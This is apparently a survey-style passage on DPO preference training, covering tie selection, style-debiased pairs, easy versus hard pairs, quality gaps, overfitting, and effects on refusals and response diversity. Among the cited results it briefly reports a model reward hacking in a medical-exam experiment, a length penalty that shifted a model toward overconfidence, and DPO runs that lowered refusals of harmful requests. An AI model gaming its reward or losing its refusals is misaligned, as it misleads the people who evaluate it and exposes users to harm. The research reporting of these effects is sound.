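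*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) examines which ties are worth including. The push from a tie is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the margin. This is 0 at a margin of 0, 0.46 at 1 and 0.91 at 3, so the policy learns nothing from a tie if it is already indifferent between the two responses. The less demanding of the paper's methods first trains a model without ties, then picks the ties with the largest margins in either direction under that model. With 500 ties and the correlation reversed, this method reached 92.1% on a hotel task, against 74.6% for ties picked at random. In a second task, where the safer response was always the right choice and emojis were the surface feature, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

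In both tasks, the experimenters could construct ties by replacing the surface details of a hotel or deleting emojis. In natural data, a large margin on a supposed tie might mean that one response is better, and this selection rule would then favour pairs wrongly labelled as ties.

### Reversing the pairs that differ only in style

In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) look for pairs of this kind in existing data. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on text about a collection of stories, then used DPO to help it recall what it had learned. The chosen response to each question was a reference answer, and the rejected one was the model's own. About two thirds of the model's answers were factually correct, so in most pairs DPO would have suppressed correct knowledge because of how the model had phrased it.

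Their method uses a judge model to identify the pairs that differ only in style, then swaps the labels on these pairs and weights each by $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of pairs with a real factual difference. With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, the weight is 2/3. The factual pairs push the policy towards the reference style with a total strength of 2, and the reversed pairs push it away with the same strength, 3 × 2/3 = 2.

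| Training | Accuracy on questions about the stories |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 56.2% |
| DPO, original settings | 52.8% |
| DPO, best of the learning rates tried | 56.5% |
| SamPO | 57.3% |
| Style-Debiased DPO | 59.2% |

These are the best results within each run. SamPO is a version of DPO that compares an equal number of tokens from both responses, so its result suggests how much correcting for length alone can achieve. Style-Debiased DPO averaged 58.6% over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so the gain over the starting model is probably real but its size is uncertain. In a single run on a test of facts that change over time, accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.738 with DPO and rose to 0.982 with the new method.

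The cancellation is exact only at the first step of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. The second condition is a reasonable approximation when all the chosen responses follow one template and one model writes all the rejected ones, but it would be much less accurate for a dataset with many generators. The method also caused repetition. By the end of training, 14% of the model's responses repeated themselves until they hit the length limit.

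### One bias in place of another

Suppressing one feature can lead the model to exploit another. If larger models write longer answers and sound more confident, a policy that can no longer gain from length can still gain from confidence. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show this with reinforcement learning in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a separate reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. Responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its score on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused the shift.

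The experiment did not use DPO, but Lamparth and colleagues extend their theory to implicit rewards. They prove that a score computed on a fixed set of responses cannot be used to distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere. Making that distinction requires examining the trained policy's outputs and measuring several features at once. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none was reported with enough information to tell which had happened.

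Yamamoto and Kawahara's run with SamPO shows why such checks matter for DPO as well. The model's accuracy rose by a point, but its responses shrank to two words, "Answer:" and a letter. By contrast, the model trained with Style-Debiased DPO wrote about 200 words, setting out what it recalled before answering.

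## Are pairs with a large quality gap good or bad training data?

A large quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses usually helps DPO, but only up to a point, and the benefit depends on how else the responses differ. Published advice ranges from training on the easiest pairs to training on the hardest. Much of this disagreement comes from how researchers define "easy". Some compare scores from a reward model, and others check whether a DPO-trained model already ranks the pair correctly. The same pair can be easy by one measure and hard by the other.

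### The case for easy pairs

Pairs with a large quality gap have more reliable labels, which is one reason to prefer them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator picks the worse of two responses 38% of the time when their scores differ by 0.5, and much less often when the gap is large. Lin et al., in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, show that larger and more consistent differences bring the loss on a sample of pairs closer to its expected value. Filtering for such pairs improved their reward models, and they extend the result to DPO. *Less is More* (2025) also selects DPO pairs with large margins, to counter the way noisy data shrinks the learned parameters.

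Doubtful labels are common in open preference datasets. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked five of these datasets with a separate reward model, which agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels in four of them. The reward model is sometimes wrong too, so the share of wrong labels may be smaller than the rate of disagreement.

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, a paper for ICLR 2026, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of difficulty by using an oracle, a reward model whose scores are treated as the truth. The larger the gap between the oracle's scores for the two responses, the easier they considered the pair. Training on easier pairs consistently worked better than training on harder ones for DPO, reward models and reinforcement learning, and the advantage was greatest for smaller base models. The easiest 20% of pairs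 often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth of the training compute. If the oracle also supplies the labels, even close pairs are labelled correctly, so label noise cannot fully explain the advantage of easier pairs.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, propose that some pairs are too hard for the model. They define a pair's difficulty by how late in training a model learns to rank it. They did ten DPO runs with each of four language models (2 to 9 billion parameters), using different subsets of the data, and recorded when the margin on each of 300 held-out pairs rose above 0.4 and stayed there. The pairs reached this point in much the same order in every run.

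Tracking this for a whole dataset would take a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues use a measure that takes less. They split the data in half, train a model with DPO on one half and compute its loss on each pair in the other half. Pairs with a high loss count as hard. This ranking, averaged over repeated splits, had a correlation of about 0.93 with the order of learning. Their method, Selective DPO, then trains only on the easiest pairs. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 scores after training on UltraFeedback, with and without the adjustment for length.

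| Training | Mistral-7B, adjusted | Mistral-7B, raw | Llama-3-8B, adjusted | Llama-3-8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 8.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| DPO, all pairs | 15.1 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 15.5 |
| DPO, easiest half | 27.1 | 28.9 | 24.9 | 25.3 |

The raw scores rose more than the length-adjusted ones, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. Their measure of difficulty may contribute to this. A pair has a low loss if a model trained on the rest of the data can predict its label, even if the model predicts it from length. If chosen responses are usually longer, the filter can discard pairs in which the chosen response is shorter, making length a more reliable predictor of the label. However, length doesn't account for the whole improvement, since the length-adjusted scores also rose by 12 and 7 points.

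To check whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the hardest 40%. This did not prevent the drop in performance. The result makes it unlikely that most of those labels were wrong, but a large minority could have been, because if 30% were wrong, flipping every label would leave 70% wrong.

Results across model sizes better support the idea that hard pairs exceed a model's ability. On a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of pairs, while one with 14 billion did best on the easiest 81%. A difficulty ranking made with the 3-billion-parameter model also helped a 7-billion-parameter model, but slightly less than its own ranking did.

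### Opposite advice from nearly the same measure

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend training on the hardest pairs. They rank pairs by their margin under a Llama-3-8B model that has already had preference training, and keep the 10% with the smallest margins, including negative ones, where the model favours the rejected response. Because the DPO loss depends only on the margin, ranking by margin is equivalent to ranking by loss for any one model. Gao and colleagues' method differs from this one because it takes the margins from models trained on the same dataset.

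Qi and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had learned only by imitation. The next table gives its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores. The last column shows their run of Selective DPO, which also used a tenth of the data.

| Dataset | All pairs | Random tenth | Tenth with smallest margins | Selective DPO, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
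| Skywork | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 17.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 16.7 |
| RLHFlow | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 | 18.1 |

The comparison with Selective DPO isn't quite fair. Gao and colleagues recommend keeping half of UltraFeedback and report that keeping only the very easiest pairs also hurts. Qi and colleagues also say the method uses policy margins and a reward model's uncertainty. This doesn't match the procedure Gao and colleagues describe, so Qi and colleagues may have tested a different method.

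Training on a random tenth of the data lost at most 1.3 points compared with training on the full dataset, and on Skywork it did better. Matching the full dataset with a small subset is therefore weak evidence for a selection rule. The fairer comparison is with a random subset of the same size, and choosing the pairs with the smallest margins beat that by 0.9 to 1.3 points on all four datasets.

Qi and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that pairs with small margins are best because their gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ is larger. But they rank pairs by the margins of a different model from the one being trained. In the model being trained, every margin starts at zero, so every pair starts with a weight of one half. Their argument works only if the same pairs are hard for different models. The consistent order of learning that Gao and colleagues observed makes this plausible, but it also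 makes the opposite advice harder to reconcile with Qi and colleagues' argument.

### When easy pairs dominate training

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, studied models that answer questions about images, where DPO can reduce invented details but also weaken general ability. They estimated each pair's difficulty from the difference between the two responses' scores, once using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, and once using log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair is easy if the chosen response scores much higher.

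Qiu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-v1.5 on 90% of a dataset and tracked implicit rewards on the remaining 10%, divided into four groups by difficulty. Rewards rose fastest for the easiest group and stayed lowest for the hardest. They call this overfitting to easy pairs, but it isn't overfitting in the textbook sense, because the rewards rose on pairs outside the training data. Most models also learn easy examples first. The curves show an imbalance, but they don't show that it caused the loss of general ability.

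Their remedy, DA-DPO, provides more direct evidence. It multiplies $\beta$ by a factor between 1 and 2 that is higher for easier pairs, and it improved on plain DPO in tests of both hallucination and general ability. A higher $\beta$ makes the slope of the loss with respect to the log-ratio gap steeper at first, but the slope flattens sooner as the gap grows. The table gives the size of this slope for a starting $\beta$ of 0.2.

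| Log-ratio gap | Hardest pair ($\beta=0.2$) | Easiest pair ($\beta=0.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 4.4 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.007 |

The easiest pairs get more weight at the start of training and less later. An improvement from this schedule suggests that a model should stop training on easy pairs once it has learned them. This is compatible with the finding that easy pairs make good data. The log-probability measure depends on length, so a pair can count as easy just because the chosen response is shorter.

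Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, report a failure with pairs whose quality gap is certain. They used questions from medical licensing exams. The chosen response was the correct answer, and the rejected response was one of the three wrong options, picked at random. They compared DPO with training the model to imitate the correct answers. The table shows the share of answers that matched exactly and a score for partial overlap in wording, which they consider the better measure.

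| Model | Exact, before training | Exact, imitation | Exact, DPO | Overlap, imitation | Overlap, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.560 | 0.680 | 0.600 | 0.145 | 0.143 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.565 | 0.775 | 0.630 | 0.134 | 0.099 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.405 | 0.570 | 0.640 | 0.124 | 0.113 |

The DPO loss fell to 0.066 for Phi and 0.030 for Qwen around step 400, then rose to a plateau. If every pair had a loss of 0.030, the margin would be 3.5 and the log-ratio gap would be 35 at the paper's $\beta$ of 0.1, which is a very large change for answers that are often only a few words long. Tanna and Jindal interpret the pattern as reward hacking followed by collapse. They argue that a model already strong in the subject learns little from a random wrong answer, whereas Llama, the weakest of the three at the start, could still learn from it.

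This explanation fits the exact-match results, but the experiment had no comparison run trained on near-misses and only one DPO run per model. Exam writers also tend to choose plausible wrong options, so the rejected answers may not have been very easy to rule out. On overlap, DPO did worse than imitation for all three models, including Llama. The experiment shows that a clear right answer and a rapidly falling loss don't guarantee a good result, but it can't isolate the effect of rejected responses that are easy to rule out.

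### How bad should the rejected response be?

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied the gap more directly. For each prompt, they sampled 200 responses from the model to be trained and scored them with a reward model. They picked seven responses: the highest and lowest scoring, and those scoring closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores when the highest-scoring response was the chosen one. The "base" models had learned to follow instructions only by imitating a public set of conversations.

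| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B base | Mistral-7B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 43.1 | 33.5 | 16.8 | 15.9 |
| 2 deviations below mean | 48.1 | 34.2 | 19.1 | 19.6 |
| 1 below | 47.8 | 31.7 | 18.6 | 17.3 |
| Mean | 47.7 | 28.9 | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| 1 above | 38.1 | 23.3 | 17.6 | 16.1 |
| 2 above | 25.9 | 19.8 | 10.6 | 8.0 |

Very small gaps gave the worst results by far. The largest gap produced the lowest training loss but never the best score, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. However, the very worst responses may be unusual failures, such as text that breaks off or repeats itself, which a model learns little by avoiding. That, rather than the size of the gap, may explain the result. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest of 200 responses lie about 2.75 standard deviations from the mean,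 so replacing the lowest response with the one two deviations below the mean narrows the gap only from 5.5 to about 4.75 standard deviations.

Xiao and colleagues recommend using the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected response. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. They found that results kept improving with this rule as they drew more samples, but not when they paired the best with the worst of all samples.

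Their results also help separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the chosen response's quality. With the gap fixed at two standard deviations, moving both responses up the scale raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 38.8 to 43.7 and then 47.8. Both base models also improved steadily, but Mistral-7B-Instruct did best at the middle position.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) also conclude, in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, that the quality of the chosen response matters most. In their experiments, better chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, whether they held the quality of the rejected responses or the quality gap fixed. Changing the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. The table above shows the same for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when the rejected response scores between the mean and two standard deviations below it, but not when the rejected response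 is nearly as good as the chosen one.

Their theory starts from the distributions of chosen and rejected responses to a prompt, $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$. If the two responses in a pair are drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The result follows from the log-odds in the Bradley-Terry model and holds even if annotators' preferences do not fit that model. Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a trained model to write much better responses than the chosen ones, but an invented example with $\beta=1$ and three kinds of response shows that their formula allows this.

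| Response | Share of chosen | Share of rejected | Ratio | Reference model | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Fair | 60% | 38% | 1.6 | 50% | 28% |
| Good | 10% | 2% | 5.0 | 40% | 70% |

Only a tenth of the chosen responses are good, but the trained model writes good ones 70% of the time because they are five times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones. This could explain how models learn from weak responses, as Geng and colleagues found they can. It requires some good responses in the data, or a model that generalises from fair ones. The same formula would amplify any difference in style between the chosen and rejected responses.

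### The same quality gap with more or less noise

A pair can thus have a large quality gap and still teach mostly style, as with the formatting habits that Curci and colleagues found in data from single pairs of generators. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, therefore compare the quality gap with the total difference between the responses. Their "distance-calibrated reward margin" is

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}.$$

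Here $r_\Delta$ is the chosen response's reward-model score minus the rejected one's, $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance between the two responses in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model.

Suppose a user asks about the history of a bridge, and the rejected response is a 120-token paragraph with the wrong opening year. In pair 1, the chosen response is the same paragraph with the year corrected. In pair 2, the chosen response also has the correct year, but is a 250-token list with bold headings. Assume the quality gap measured by the reward model is 1 for both pairs, so the numerator is $0.731-0.5=0.231$.

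| Invented values | Quality gap | Edit distance | Log-probability difference | DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1: corrected year | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.231 / 8 = 0.029 |
| Pair 2: corrected year, length and format | 1 | 180 | 60 | 0.231 / 241 = 0.001 |

Pair 1 scores 30 times higher, although a selection rule based on the quality gap alone would treat the pairs as equal.

To test DCRM, Huang and Goyal trained models on datasets with different average DCRM values and compared the gains on AlpacaEval. The gains correlated with DCRM at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the quality gap alone and −0.51 for edit distance. They also reselected pairs from existing pools of responses to maximise DCRM, which gave better results than the original pairs.

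Two of their datasets contained the same texts, with one response to each prompt from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B. In one dataset a reward model picked the better response, and in the other Gemma's response was always the chosen one, so roughly 30% of the labels differed. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 14.2 before training, 20.0 after training with the reward model's labels and 10.3 after training with the labels that always favoured Gemma. Choosing responses by which model wrote them can therefore do harm even when the texts are the same.

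Pair 1 has a drawback that DCRM doesn't measure. Nearly identical responses are the most prone to likelihood displacement, and filtering by CHES score would remove many such pairs. Huang and Goyal's results don't show which effect is stronger, because their datasets had average edit distances of roughly 340 to 540 tokens, far more than a correction of one or two tokens.

### What the gap contains in reasoning data

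One kind of quality gap in mathematics is between a right answer and a wrong one. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether this gap matters by training Nemotron-8B on pairs of solutions that a smaller model had written to the same 3,500 problems. They tried all four combinations of right and wrong answers for the preferred and rejected solutions. The model scored about 71.1% on mathematics before this training and between 71.9% and 73.0% after it. Preferring right answers to wrong ones worked best, but even preferring wrong answers to right ones helped.

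Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning. That is possible, but a gain that persists when the labels are reversed could also occur because DPO can move probability towards responses the model already favours, as in the squeezing effect. This might help a capable model whichever answer is labelled as chosen.

One study separates the difference in ability between the two models that generate the responses from the difference in quality within each pair. It took all rejected responses from the same 3-billion-parameter model and chosen responses from increasingly strong models. A judge rated how well each step followed from the last on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average gap in ratings between chosen and rejected responses grew from 0.96 to 2.08. Scores on mathematics, the subject of the training data, barely changed, but scores on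 science and coding rose steadily.

Within one dataset, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps worked about as well as training on all 16,500. On hard mathematics problems, the model trained on the full set scored 60%, and those trained on the selected subsets scored within 0.65 points of that. Selecting pairs by the gap in how well the steps followed from one another was the most reliable method. A random subset might have come close too, as with the chat datasets above.

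### Learning from hard pairs without the DPO loss

Pairs with a small quality gap may be poor training data for DPO but still contain good responses. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat a pair as harder the closer its two ratings are in UltraFeedback, where about half the pairs differ by less than one point. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 easy, medium or hard pairs. The easier the pairs, the better the model did on AlpacaEval 2 and the higher its reward accuracy and margins were.

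Their method, MixDPO, first uses DPO on the easier pairs, then trains the model to imitate the chosen response in the 7,387 pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.5. MixDPO outperformed DPO and several variants, especially on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score. Pang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the imitation stage, which counteracts DPO's tendency to produce overly long responses.

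Training a model to imitate the chosen response cannot lower that response's probability in the way DPO can, but it makes the response's quality more important. Pang and colleagues started from models trained on a public set of conversations, so their result may not apply to stronger models such as the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which did badly with an added likelihood term.

### Which disagreements remain

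Much of the dispute comes from differing definitions. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, distinguish a reward model's gap, which measures how much better the chosen response is, from the trained model's own margin, which measures how much it has already learned. The model has the most left to learn from pairs with a large gap and a small margin, which are "easy" by the first measure and "hard" by the second. They score each pair by subtracting the size of the margin from the size of the gap.

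Taking absolute values protects the score from some labelling errors. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the language model scored the correct one 5.5 higher. Simple subtraction would give $6.2-(-5.5)=11.7$ and put this mislabelled pair near the top. With absolute values, the score is 0.7, which is below the dataset's average of about 1.3. However, the rule also discards pairs where the reward model is right and the language model scores the wrong answer much higher.

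Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the 40% of pairs with the highest scores. The models did better on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 than when trained on a random 40%, by 2.5 and 6.2 points respectively. They also did better than when the pairs were selected by the gap or the margin alone. These runs mostly used SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, but the selection rules ranked in the same order with DPO.

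Model size accounts for some of the remaining differences, since Wibisono and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both found that smaller models depend more on easy pairs. The choice of benchmark also matters. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a wider gap between generators appears to help on coding but not on mathematics, and random wrong answers appear to work with Llama-3.2-3B only when the metric counts exact matches.

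None of these factors resolves the conflict between Gao and colleagues and Qi and colleagues. Both groups ranked pairs by how well DPO-trained models already handled them, trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and used AlpacaEval 2. On UltraFeedback, the one dataset they share, training on the easiest half of the pairs raised the length-adjusted score by 7 to 12 points over training on the full dataset, while training on the hardest tenth only matched the full dataset. This favours easy pairs, but the starting models and the models used for ranking differed, and neither group compared the easiest and hardest pairs at the subset size the other recommends.

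## How does overfitting show in training and on benchmarks?

The clearest sign that a DPO run has trained for too long is a win rate that rises early and then falls while the loss and reward accuracy keep improving. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to a fixed alternative, such as the starting model's response. DPO usually raises chat win rates but reduces the variety of a model's responses, and it can raise or lower mathematics and safety scores. Some of these declines come from the data or the starting model, so stopping earlier would not prevent them.

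### Win rates that rise and then fall

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summarisation, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss gives no gradient for a pair once its margin reaches 1. They tried seven values of $\beta$ and found that the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. The same experiments showed that the loss and reward accuracy are weak indicators of quality.

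With all three losses, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from the reference model, then declined as it moved further. At low $\beta$, most runs did best after a quarter of the first epoch. Memorising repeated examples cannot explain such an early decline, because training had not yet reached most of the pairs. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference and its win rate declined almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

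The curves fit a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $R$ is the quality score and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and is back at zero, its starting value, at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. A parabola in $d$ fits about as well, so the shape of the curve doesn't point to a particular mechanism.

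Newer models show the same pattern. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarise Reddit posts, using a "golden" reward model both to label the data and to evaluate the summaries. At $\beta=0.01$, DPO and most of the variants they tried peaked after 30% to 40% of the data, then got worse as the KL divergence grew.

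They trace the decline to a penalty hidden in the DPO loss. For small margins,

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) \approx \log 2 - \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m^2}{8}.$$

The second term pushes the margin up, and the third, squared term limits its growth. If both responses in every pair were fresh samples from the policy, reducing the average squared term would also reduce the KL divergence. But the pairs in a fixed dataset are not fresh samples, and the squared term works less like a KL penalty as the policy moves further. In a toy problem with four possible responses, the gradients of the two penalties pointed in similar directions at high $\beta$ but could point in opposing directions at low $\beta$. The approximation also becomes less accurate as margins grow. The three-term formula reaches its minimum at a margin of 2, whereas the real loss keeps falling as the margin increases.

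In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising while the win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. The model was not overfitting by the textbook definition, because what it learned carried over to new pairs, but its responses still got worse. Their run with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled responses to each prompt, showed no such decline over the range they tested, but at small distances from the reference model DPO had the higher win rate for the same KL divergence.

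### Why the loss and reward accuracy miss the decline

Both measures score responses already in the dataset, but users see responses the model generates. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. Everyone prefers A to B and B to C, but the dataset compares only A with B. The table shows two invented policies at $\beta=1$, with ties counting as half a win.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate against reference |
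|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.693 | 50% |
| X | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.288 | 58% |
| Y | 20% | 5% | 75% | 0.223 | 25.5% |

Policy Y has the lowest loss because it makes A four times as likely as B, but it produces the worst response three quarters of the time. Reward accuracy is 100% for both X and Y, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) describes DPO as lacking "win rate-correspondence", meaning that a lower DPO loss does not necessarily mean a higher win rate. This is true even though the ideal DPO policy is also ideal for an objective that maximises win rate with a KL penalty. The mismatch remains when the penalty is counted, because the loss can fall while neither the win rate nor the divergence from the reference model improves. The loss is therefore a poor basis for choosing between checkpoints (copies of the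 model saved during training).

The theory of Wills and colleagues shows where the link breaks. Their "contextual preference accuracy" is reward accuracy over the whole population of pairs, with half credit for a margin of zero. Its ceiling depends on agreement among annotators: if 70% of them agree on every pair, no model can score above 70%. They prove that

$$\text{best accuracy} - \text{accuracy} \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\text{loss} - \text{lowest loss}},$$

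where the loss is also an average over the population. A policy whose loss is within 0.005 of the minimum is therefore within 10 percentage points of the best accuracy. So a low loss does guarantee good accuracy, provided it is low on new pairs as well as the training ones. But the population consists of responses like those in the dataset, however much the policy's own responses have changed. Good accuracy on such pairs guarantees nothing about the new responses.

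Accuracy can also understate how much a model gains from training on more labels. When He and colleagues varied the amount of data, held-out accuracy levelled off at about half the dataset, but the win rate kept improving well beyond that.

### Mathematics, code and instruction following

DPO can improve a model's reasoning when imitation can't. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open model family, further imitation of the chosen responses in its preference data lowered the score on every evaluation task, while DPO on the same pairs produced gains.

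The gains can vanish if training continues too long. *GroupDPO* (2026) tests a family of losses that compare several responses to a prompt at once. The table shows one of these losses applied to the imitation-trained version of Olmo 3 7B, with and without a term that rewards a high likelihood for the chosen responses. AIME 2024 is a set of competition problems, and MATH500 is a larger, easier set. Each run ended at step 1,139.

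| Likelihood term | $\beta$ | Earlier checkpoint | AIME 2024, earlier | AIME 2024, end | MATH500, earlier | MATH500, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | Step 200 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 74.2 | 0.0 |
| Yes | 2 | Step 500 | 29.8 | 23.5 | 87.4 | 85.8 |
| Yes | 5 | Step 600 | 33.3 | 24.2 | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| Yes | 10 | Step 600 | 33.3 | 29.4 | 87.4 | 86.6 |
| Yes | 15 | Step 1,100 | 29.6 | 26.5 | 86.6 | 87.2 |

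Without the likelihood term, all six mathematics scores fell to zero. The model had probably stopped producing usable answers, since a model that was only worse at mathematics would still get some easy problems right. The likelihood term prevented this, which suggests that likelihood displacement was the cause. The smaller declines in the other rows are harder to interpret. In the last row, AIME 2024 fell by 3.1 points in just 39 steps, so differences of that size are probably noise. The fall of 9.1 points at $\beta=5$ looks real, but part of it may be a selection effect if the earlier checkpoints were picked for their scores.

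When mathematics scores fail to improve and there is no such collapse, the data are the more likely cause, as with the single-pair datasets of Curci and colleagues. Instruction-following scores tend to rise, sometimes while other scores fall. IFEval checks format rules, which a model may learn from the same regularities in form that are only shortcuts on other tasks, so a higher IFEval score is weak evidence of better answers in general.

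### Truthfulness and refusals

Results on factual questions are mixed. DPO raised exact-match scores in Tanna and Jindal's medical exam experiment but at first lowered accuracy in Yamamoto and Kawahara's questions about stories. Changing the learning rate removed that loss, so the training settings caused at least part of it. Blank and colleagues found an increase in sycophancy that had a different cause, since it depended on which two models had written the responses.

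Refusals of harmful requests can fall because of overfitting or because of the preference data itself. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, the data used for Olmo 3, and found that the model was less safe after DPO than after the imitation stage. They had predicted this change from the preference pairs by finding features that were more common in chosen than in rejected responses. To identify the features, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into parts that often match recognisable concepts. Some of the chosen responses complied with unsafe requests. Across groups of features, the predicted and actual changes in the model's responses matched closely ($R^2=0.9$). The model became less safe because it learned from the preferences in the data, and a shorter run would only have weakened everything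 it learned.

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) first trained OLMo-3-7B to imitate a larger model's answers to prompts about violence. An automatic filter then passed 99.8% of its responses on cybercrime and 95.6% on violence. DPO, with the larger model's answers as the chosen responses, cut these figures to 74.5% and 63.1%. The data are a less convincing explanation here, because two related preference losses, KTO and ORPO, kept both figures above 95% with the same synthetic data, and so did DPO on Llama-3.1-8B. The failure therefore required a particular combination of loss and model. Displacement is a plausible explanation, since the model had just learned to give the chosen answers and could easily lose probability on them, but Karouzos and colleagues did not track those probabilities. In Razin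 and colleagues' experiment, displacement caused DPO to halve the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### Chat win rates and the variety of responses

DPO gains most on chat win rates. In He and colleagues' main experiments, GPT-5.2 preferred the DPO model's responses to those of its starting model in 84.3% of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. After training on UltraFeedback, the figure on AlpacaEval 2 prompts was 69.1%, or 68.7% after adjusting for length. Such gains were easier because the starting model was a base model that had only gone through imitation training.

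A judge that reads one response at a time can't detect when a model gives nearly the same response every time. In the domain-shift study, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each text from Llama-3.1-8B and measured how far apart they were in meaning. The average distance was 0.46 after imitation training and 0.24 after DPO. It fell below 0.1 when a larger model wrote the chosen summaries, yet the judge gave the models trained this way the highest win rates. About 10% of these models' summaries followed one template, opening with "The article discusses", and the larger model used the same template about as often.

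The same three researchers measured Olmo 3's output diversity across its training stages in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The Think version reasons at length before answering, while the Instruct version answers directly. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
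|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Think had little diversity left when DPO began, but this can't explain the whole difference, because DPO removed only about a tenth of the remaining diversity in Think and more than a third in Instruct. The two versions also used different preference pairs, and Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT. The rest of the difference could come from either the data or the starting model, and this comparison can't show which.

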